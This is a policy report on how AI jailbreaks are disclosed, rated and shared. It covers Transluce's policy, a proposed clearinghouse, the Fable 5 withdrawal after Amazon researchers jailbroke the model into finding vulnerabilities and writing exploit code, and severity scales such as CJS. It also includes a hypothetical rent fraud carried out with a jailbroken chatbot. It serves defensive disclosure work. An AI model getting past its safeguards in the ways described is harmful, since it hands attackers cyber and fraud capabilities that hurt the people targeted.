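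Google and Anthropic are becoming more open about software flaws. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish bounty reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Google did not mention jailbreaks in the announcement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google among the developers that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline likewise applies to flaws it finds in other people's software. This openness contrasts awkwardly with Anthropic's biological bounty, although a software vendor can at least send its customers a patch.

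### Transluce's 60-day policy

Independent testers can also set their own disclosure terms. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides the lab's findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people could use it to cause near-term harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. This includes the most serious safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those involving cyberattacks or biology. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a genuine effort to address the problem. It may also tell the developers and hosting platforms of other systems that the flaw might affect.

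Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws, which include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in time and whether secrecy would make the public safer. For many of these flaws, an embargo would do little good. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, parents can act on a public warning immediately, and an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

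Because a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, a strict reading excludes a universal jailbreak of an open-weight model that can't be fixed, even if it is extremely dangerous. The developer would then have no general promise of advance notice. Transluce probably doesn't intend this, since it lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. In practice, its exception for information hazards would cover the case, since Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, "especially for open weight models", or give developers more detail than it gives the public.

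The exception is sensible, but Transluce alone decides when to apply it. The policy doesn't provide for an outside reviewer or set a date for the lab to reconsider what it has withheld. Transluce has less reason than a developer to hide a model's failures, but readers can't tell how often it uses the exception unless it publishes a count.

Transluce may also hold back some of its attack prompts so that it can check the repair. If a developer has trained its model to refuse the 20 prompts in the report, testing the model on another 20 it has never seen will show whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness. A non-disclosure agreement that Transluce signed to get special access to a model can override the 60-day limit. Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives developers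 a reason to adopt such a policy, but publishing without notice puts users at risk if the flaw is a working jailbreak.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would have four functions:

1. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked.
2. It would grade each report on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
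3. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share their fixes.
4. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

They see FLARE-AI, which can send reports into CERT/CC's process, as a first step. A clearinghouse would know when several people had found the same jailbreak, and could then shorten the embargo or warn the public sooner.

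One objection to a clearinghouse is security. Unlike FLARE-AI, it would need a central store of reports, because it could hardly grade jailbreaks without holding them. Deleting the prompts once a jailbreak is fixed would limit the damage from a break-in but prevent the repeated testing that Cattell and colleagues propose. Telling every developer at once brings back the risk of leaks.

Checking reporters' identities may keep out honest finders as well as people who want working jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously, since some of them have broken a developer's terms of service. A clearinghouse could perhaps accept reports from anyone and check identities only before paying a bounty or sharing other people's findings.

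The arrangement also depends on developers, who have reasons not to join. They would pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale, but would receive unflattering statistics. A developer that stayed out would avoid much of this scrutiny. Developers of open-weight models might see little point in joining an embargo if they couldn't fix the copies already in use. If developers did join, their funding and their role in writing the scale could give them influence over an organisation meant to be independent of them.

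A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would probably also receive many long, duplicate reports. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as it did in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people now use AI to find flaws and write about them. The clearinghouse would need specialists in biology or chemistry to judge whether a model's answer was really dangerous. CERT/CC already turns away some valid reports for lack of resources. If a clearinghouse did the same, the finder would have a working jailbreak and would still have to email developers individually.

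## Rating how dangerous a jailbreak is

A disclosure rule needs some rating of severity, because anyone who receives jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first, whom to warn and how much to keep from the public. A developer that withdrew its model over every jailbreak could not keep it available for long. If the developer instead treated all reports as equally urgent, it might deal with a prompt that makes a chatbot swear before one that helps people attack hospitals.

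Software security rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. Companies use these scores to help decide what to patch first. AI developers had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when a dispute over one report took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The partners use it for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

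According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report of a jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. One official said that the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

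That evening, 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak.

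Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, and it names eight of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

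This is fairly good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it doesn't say how many attempts the weaker models needed or whether the testers told them which part of the program contained the flaw, which would make it much easier to find. Anthropic also describes what the jailbreak unlocked as routine defensive work, though it lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block.

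The government's side comes mostly from unnamed people. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It says this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, and that the severity of the weakness "remains contested".

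The accounts also differ on how many jailbreaks there were. CNAS says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one jailbreak. Axios reports calls from the other companies, but those calls may have been about Amazon's finding.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask, and that defenders need models that can answer. Her reading supports Anthropic's, although Anthropic showed her the report.

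The two sides may have been rating different things. Anthropic rated what this jailbreak could do. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, which suggests that the government was more worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. If researchers could get past those safeguards in a small way within two days, somebody might soon get past them in a much larger way, even if Anthropic rated this jailbreak correctly.

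To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

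The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Programmers now face more false alarms because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Whether those false alarms are justified depends on how severe the jailbreak was, and the government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate its severity.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A few days later, Anthropic published a draft rating scale that it had begun working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

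| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
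| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, once the attacker has it | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

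Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A prompt that anybody can paste, but that produces only beginner's advice, scores low on capability gain and high on ease. A jailbreak that takes a prompting expert all day, but lets the model find flaws no other tool can find, scores high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell the good ones from the bad.

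The grader adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples for the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

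The calculated level is a minimum. Graders may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One of the model's answers is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with another unfixed problem.

The second reason would apply to most jailbreaks of open-weight models.

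Because of this rule, a developer can't get a CJS-3 rating lowered to CJS-2 by promising to watch its users closely. It can still dispute the four scores, especially the one for capability gain, because a 0 there ends the grading at CJS-0. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would probably get CJS-0. It's unclear whether a grader could then raise the level for one of the three reasons.

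The scale also doesn't measure how a jailbreak or its fix affects defenders. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells firms to weigh their models' benefits to defenders, because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. A CJS level can help a developer decide how urgently to act, but not how many harmless requests it should be willing to block.

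### How the baseline moves

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. It lets an attacker run almost any code on the affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives its CVSS score as 10, the maximum, and reports an estimate that it affected 10% of all digital assets.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell at two different dates. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing. The CJS level measures what the attacker gains from the model, so it can fall while the flaw's CVSS score, which measures what an attacker can do with the flaw, stays at 10.

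So a rating needs a date, and somebody has to redo it from time to time. A coordinator that withholds a report because the jailbreak is severe could check every few months whether other tools now offer the same help, and publish once they do. It would also need to check newer models, because a technique that unlocks nothing special in this year's model may still work on next year's, which can do more.

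A moving baseline can also lead graders to underrate jailbreaks. Suppose three companies release models that can find the same dangerous flaws. Each company can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other two already offer, so all three jailbreaks get a low rating, even though attackers have more options than before. This is like the ten researchers who each justify publishing by pointing to the other nine. Graders could partly avoid this problem by treating a jailbreak that works on all three models as one finding and comparing it with the tools that would remain if all three companies fixed it.

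### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework aims to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS. It scores each of four components from 0 to 3, and, as in Anthropic's draft, the baseline moves as other tools improve. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

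Capability gain limits the effect of the other components. Two invented jailbreaks, each scored from 0 to 3 on four components, show why this matters. The first gets 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else. The second gets 3 for capability gain, breadth and ease, but only 1 for discoverability. Adding the scores gives both 10 out of 12, but the first lets many people do something they could nearly do already, while the second gives whoever finds it a dangerous new capability.

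One simple limit would be to count no component for more than the capability gain. The first jailbreak's score would then fall to 4, because each of its 3s would count as 1, and the second's would stay at 10. Anthropic's draft has this kind of limit only when the capability gain is 0.

An older score takes a different approach. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, rates a jailbreak out of 10 using four fractions:

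Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × harmful subjects covered + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score of 6.95 to an example jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, covers 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. The formula leaves out capability gain and discoverability, so a jailbreak that produces only what a search engine would find could score well. Unlike Anthropic's four axes, the formula does count how many vendors have the weakness, which a coordinator needs to know before deciding whom to tell.

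### The same jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a leading model to help with several kinds of cyberattack. The table uses Anthropic's four axes, with invented scores from 0 to 3 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Axis | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Somebody posts it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
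| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| **Total out of 12** | **7** | **10** |

The model and the prompt have not changed, so publication accounts for the extra 3 points. On a scale where each level is several times worse than the last, that could be a large increase in danger.

A coordinator deciding whether to publish therefore needs the second total. If it releases the report because the confidential total of 7 seems mild enough, the total will be 10 once the report is public. The coordinator could also estimate a total for a version without the prompt. If a general description would raise discoverability only to 1, the total would be 8, and the two-point difference would roughly measure how much redaction reduces the danger.

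The scoring may also give finders an incentive to publish jailbreaks. If the researcher keeps quiet, her discovery gets a lower rating, and the developer may handle her report later or pay her less for it. If she posts the jailbreak, she gets an urgent response. A developer could avoid this by basing repair deadlines and any payments on what the total would be if the jailbreak became public.

A discoverability score of 0 for a confidential report also assumes that nobody else will find the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a technique that is very easy to find and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but a jailbreak can easily be both. The full score seems safer in that case, since a technique that is easy to find will probably not stay secret for long, even if the first person to find it is discreet.

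### Who does the grading

Developers are writing both scales, and they will usually be the first to apply them. A low rating saves a developer work and embarrassment, and after June 2026 it might also help keep a model on the market. The Fable 5 case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a rating. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models, chose the outside expert who read the report, and was the one to announce CAISI's opinion of its safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right, but it wanted a low rating, and most of the public evidence for one came through the company itself.

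The other parties weren't neutral either. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and it is now helping to write the scale graders would use to judge reports like its own. Axios describes the episode as part of a long-running battle between the Trump administration and Anthropic, so a government grader might not have settled the matter.

There is a good argument for letting developers grade first, since they have the model and the logs and can act within hours. Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Waiting for a committee would be a mistake in such cases. But somebody else could check the grade afterwards, as the clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave would. Checking would be easier if developers published the score on each axis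 and the reason for it. An outsider with access to the evidence can test the claim that two other public models found the same flaws, but a grade of "CJS-1" alone gives them little to check.

Independent tests of whole models can show that a developer's general claims about its safeguards are too generous, but they can't settle the rating of a particular jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the testing organisation FAR.AI complains that laboratories have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a similar effort by Gray Swan, a safety startup that says it pays for its public evaluations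 itself and controls the findings.

A researcher who gets a low grade also can't tell whether it is fair if the criteria are secret, like those Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise in the biological bounties. Anthropic's cyber draft is much better in this respect, because anybody can read the axes and argue about them.

Some secrecy about grading may still be justified, since detailed examples of what experts consider most dangerous could show attackers what to aim for. The Forum has all its material on AI and cyber threats reviewed before publication for similar reasons, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. The general axes reveal almost nothing, and an example based on a famous old flaw such as Log4Shell is also safe. The rating of a current jailbreak is more sensitive. Publishing "CJS-4, not yet fixed" next to a model's name creates a strong attention hazard, even if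 the method is left out. Developers could share such a rating immediately with the people who have to act on it, and with everyone else after the fix.

### Jailbreaks that the cyber scales do not cover

Both new scales are for cyberattacks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar, so a jailbreak for writing fake charity appeals might get no CJS rating.

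Biology is the more serious gap. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, and FAR.AI's hundreds of jailbreaks included biological ones. The same four axes could apply, but at least two would need a different rubric.

Capability gain is hard to measure in biology. In a cyber case, a grader can give the same code to a weaker model and run the resulting exploit on a test machine to see whether it works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen this way, so the grader has to rely on expert judgement. A written explanation of how the model's answer goes beyond the textbooks could itself be an information hazard.

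Anthropic's definition of ease of weaponisation would be misleading for biological jailbreaks, because it covers only the skill needed to use the language model. A biological prompt that works on the first try would get the top score, no matter how much laboratory work it would take to turn the answer into a weapon. A scale for biological jailbreaks would have to score that work too.

Even with a good biological scale, jailbreaks rated 3 for biology and 3 for cyber might not be equally serious, since an epidemic could kill far more people than most attacks on software. A developer that received reports of both at once would still have to decide which to work on first.

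## Giving different readers different parts of a report

Most people who need to know about a jailbreak don't need the jailbreak itself. An engineer training a classifier needs the text that got past the previous classifier, but a tenant who might fall for a scam only needs to be able to recognise it. Tiered access means giving these readers different parts of the same report.

### What each reader needs

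The developer of the affected model needs real examples. Anthropic was able to compare Fable 5 with weaker models because it had a written report of the jailbreak. It probably could not have done this from the government's verbal account alone.

A developer may not need many examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accepted that no defence had proved unbreakable, and tried instead to block new jailbreaks soon after the first sighting. They took six known types of jailbreak and proceeded like this:

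1. They gave the defence one successful example of each type.
2. A language model wrote 1,000 similar attempts for each type.
3. They trained a classifier, which screens requests before the main model answers, on these attempts and on harmless questions.
4. They tested the classifier on new jailbreaks of the same six types, and on altered versions it had not seen.

Averaged over three models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 99.6% for the original types and by 93.6% for the altered versions. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. A simpler defence that looked for fixed patterns in the text did well on the original types but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. This is a good reason to test a fix on prompts the developer hasn't seen, which Transluce's policy allows.

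The researchers tested 2024 models and chose the altered prompts in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until something worked. They also assumed that a developer can tell afterwards which answers were harmful. In the later case of Fable 5, Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks, which is encouraging, but the classifier also interrupts more ordinary coding work. It is probably harder to block a technique without blocking harmless requests when they look so much like the harmful ones.

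If a few examples are enough, a reporter has no reason to send a hundred. But an attacker with a capable model might turn one example into many, so a report with a single prompt isn't much safer than a report with twenty.

Other developers need enough detail to test their own models. A coordinator could send the example prompts to all of them, or it could run the prompts against each company's model and send them only to the companies whose models fail. If ten companies take part and the jailbreak works on three companies' models, the other seven don't receive the prompts. The coordinator would need to repeat the test when those seven release new models.

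Companies that build products on a model usually can't retrain it, so they have less use for the jailbreak prompt. They need to know which version to switch to and how to recognise an attack on their own service from technical traces, such as web addresses or file signatures, which security teams call indicators of compromise.

Officials mostly need to know how severe the problem is and how often people have exploited it, so they can decide whether to warn anyone or open an investigation. But government testers need the same examples as the developer if officials ask them to confirm that a fix works.

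The public needs to know that the event happened and whether the developer has fixed the model. Potential victims also need a description of the fraud, which they can use even if the developer hasn't fixed the model.

### One report in four versions

Suppose a woman uses a jailbroken chatbot to write messages in which she poses as a letting agent and asks tenants to pay their rent into a new bank account. Eleven tenants pay. A bank reports the fraud to the developer on 2 March, and the developer finds the conversations in its logs. A coordinator tests the jailbreak on other companies' models, and it works on two of them. The developer fixes its model on 9 March, and the slower of the other two companies fixes its own on 30 March.

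The table shows one way to divide the report.

| Field | Affected developer (2 March) | The two other developers (3 March) | Companies using the model, and officials (4 March) | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Time of each conversation | Date of the report | First and last known use | Month of the fraud on 4 March; dates of the report and fixes on 31 March |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Exact version | Product and version | Name on 31 March |
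| Harm | Full account, without the tenants' details | Type of fraud | Type of fraud, number of victims and total loss | How to recognise the scam, on 4 March |
| Class of technique | Full explanation | Full explanation | Severity rating only | Broad category on 31 March |
| Prompt | Full text | A few working examples | Withheld | Withheld, with a review every year |
| Output | Full text | One sample | A scam message with names removed | A paraphrased message on 4 March |
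| Detection | Everything in its logs | Useful signals, in confidence | The web address and bank account she used | "A bank reported the fraud" on 31 March |
| Fix | Test results as it works | How the fix works | What to update, and which harmless requests it may block | Whether each company has fixed its model, on 31 March |

The public gets the warning about the scam almost immediately because it helps tenants and gives an attacker very little. The warning doesn't have to mention AI, because a tenant who rings the letting agent before changing the payment details is safe from the fraud whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

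Naming the model on 4 March would be an attention hazard, since the model is still vulnerable. Companies that use it need to know anyway to protect their customers. The coordinator waits until 31 March to tell everyone else because one of the three models remains vulnerable until 30 March. By then, the dates are useful evidence of how quickly each developer responded, and withholding them would mainly protect the slow developer.

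Publishing the date field can do harm while the woman is still at large. The developer needs exact times to find the right logs, but if the woman saw those times in a newspaper, she could work out which of her accounts the developer had noticed.

The sample output lets the other developers judge whether their tests have succeeded. A model may appear to comply with a harmful request but produce something useless, so counting every answer that isn't a refusal would exaggerate the problem.

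Banks need the account number quickly to stop payments, but publishing it would alert the woman, and she could open another account. The signals in the developer's logs are even more sensitive because other offenders could learn to avoid them, so only the people who run similar monitoring see them.

The prompt has no public release date because some copies of a model may stay vulnerable for years. The coordinator reviews the decision to withhold it every year, so that it doesn't stay secret just because nobody has reconsidered it. If the prompt no longer works on anything in use and the technique doesn't help against newer models, the coordinator could release the prompt to researchers and later to everyone.

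A developer with hundreds of reports won't write four versions of each by hand. Software could produce them from a form that specifies who can read each field. A person would need to check any free text, because a reporter can easily include much of the prompt in a box labelled "describe the harm".

Readers may also combine versions of the report. If a bank employee leaks the model's version number and the severity rating on 5 March, anyone who has read the public warning can guess which model to use for this fraud. Before sending a new version, the coordinator therefore has to consider what someone could learn by combining it with those already in circulation.

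### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how far a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current standard, which dates from August 2022. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* lists four colours and one stricter variant.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What it might cover in the rent fraud |
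|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people taking part in the exchange | The suspect's name, mentioned on a call between investigators |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The prompt |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | The web address and bank account |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community or sector, but not through public channels | Advice to letting agents about the scam |
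| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public warning |

Labelling a working jailbreak RED could stop a developer from fixing it. According to NCSC-NL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, recipients of RED information may share it only with the sender and each other. If the prompt goes to one person in the developer's security team, that person needs the sender's permission to show it to the colleague who trains the classifier. AMBER+STRICT lets the colleague see the prompt but still keeps it inside the company.

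The GREEN label allows sharing too widely for any method that works. NCSC-NL says GREEN information may be posted on a closed internet forum, and a forum for a whole industry may have thousands of members.

INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* explains that senders can add their own conditions to AMBER information and that recipients must follow them. The colours cover only who may read something, so a sender who wants the restriction to end on 31 March, or wants recipients to use a prompt only for testing safeguards, has to write that down separately.

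The labels also work only if recipients choose to honor them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the protocol as having "no legal teeth whatsoever". A company that wants a legal remedy for a leak also needs a contract.

### Sharing between developers

The largest AI companies have such a contract. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

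- vulnerabilities and flaws, including jailbreaks;
- threats, such as who might be attacking a model and what traces they leave;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about some of Anthropic's published jailbreak findings and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The agreement matters because competitors who exchange information in private can get into trouble under antitrust law, and a jailbreak report may reveal something about how a rival's product works. The Forum's lawyers and engineers therefore built legal protections and a secure way to send the material.

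The agreement also restricts how recipients use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, all limited to safety and security. A firm that learned of a competitor's weakness could use the information to check its own model but not to win the competitor's customers.

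Public evidence about how well this works comes almost entirely from the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that the information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It didn't say how many reports were shared or how quickly other firms typically heard about a jailbreak, and it gave no example of an attack that sharing had stopped. The word "repositories" suggests that members exchange examples and not just summaries, which Peng and colleagues' results would support.

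MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a service called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Any organisation can submit an incident involving an AI system, and MITRE then considers that organisation for membership. Members receive protected, anonymised data about incidents at other organisations. The prospect of membership gives companies a reason to contribute. However, anonymising a report doesn't make a prompt copied from it less dangerous.

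### Sharing with government

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed that developers, outside researchers and others report AI capabilities that are dangerous, or that defenders might use, to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders, mostly working groups of government agencies responsible for a particular risk, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public heard.

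This differs from disclosing a jailbreak because no patch can remove a capability from the world. If a biological design tool became much better at designing pathogens, health agencies could start on countermeasures and companies that sell computing power could look more closely at certain customers, even if the tool's makers did nothing. The tier of readers who can act therefore includes many organisations that have never trained a model.

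Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might then overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything for fear of penalties, or report nothing because they are unsure of their legal protection. O'Brien and colleagues made their proposal partly in response to reporting duties under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

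The clearinghouse that the US did create is narrower. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order of 2 June 2026, Trump told the Treasury to form it with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks that they are real, and helps prioritize patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If somebody jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse clearly covers the flaw but may not cover the jailbreak.

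The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities but gave no figures. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that officials declined to name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data.

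A month later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave more details of the process. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE, CERT/CC's existing system for coordinated disclosure. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had read Amazon's jailbreak report, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. She also urged the government to record a baseline now, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

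Anthropic has promised to take part. After the Fable 5 episode, it also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its new safeguards, and share its threat intelligence reports with government partners before publishing them.

Advance notice gives officials a chance to warn potential victims or ask for time to make an arrest. But Anthropic's promise doesn't specify how much notice they will get or what happens if they want something removed. They might have a good reason, such as an active investigation, or they might find the report embarrassing. Anthropic could reduce suspicion that material was removed to avoid embarrassment by recording in each published report whether it had removed anything at a government's request.

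### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, biologists and the US government tried to limit some research details to a select group of readers, but gave up within four months. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

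The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. It thought the findings were useful because they showed health agencies that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic. It also thought a pandemic started by accident or on purpose could be so severe that the details should not be public.

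Flu researchers had a legitimate use for the missing details. A laboratory that monitors bird flu might want to know which mutations to look for, and a vaccine maker might want to test its products. The government therefore said it would set up a way to give the full papers to people with a real need for them. *Science* said its willingness to redact would depend heavily on such a plan.

Nobody found a workable way to give the full papers only to readers who qualified. Somebody would have had to hold the papers, decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and deal with recipients who passed them on. Openly published scientific work is generally free of US export controls, but details withheld from publication might not be, so sending them to a foreign laboratory could require a licence. If a federal agency held the full papers, people could request them under freedom of information law.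 The Dutch government separately insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

Limiting who could read the results also raised a question of fairness between countries. Fouchier's team had worked from an Indonesian strain of the virus. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples for a time in 2007, partly because it feared it could not afford vaccines that other countries made from them. Telling countries that supply viruses that they might not qualify to read the results would have discouraged them from sharing more samples.

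In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 people, including the researchers, journal representatives and funders, to Geneva to discuss the problem. They concluded that it wasn't practical in the time available to redact the papers and give the full versions only to selected readers, and that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay.

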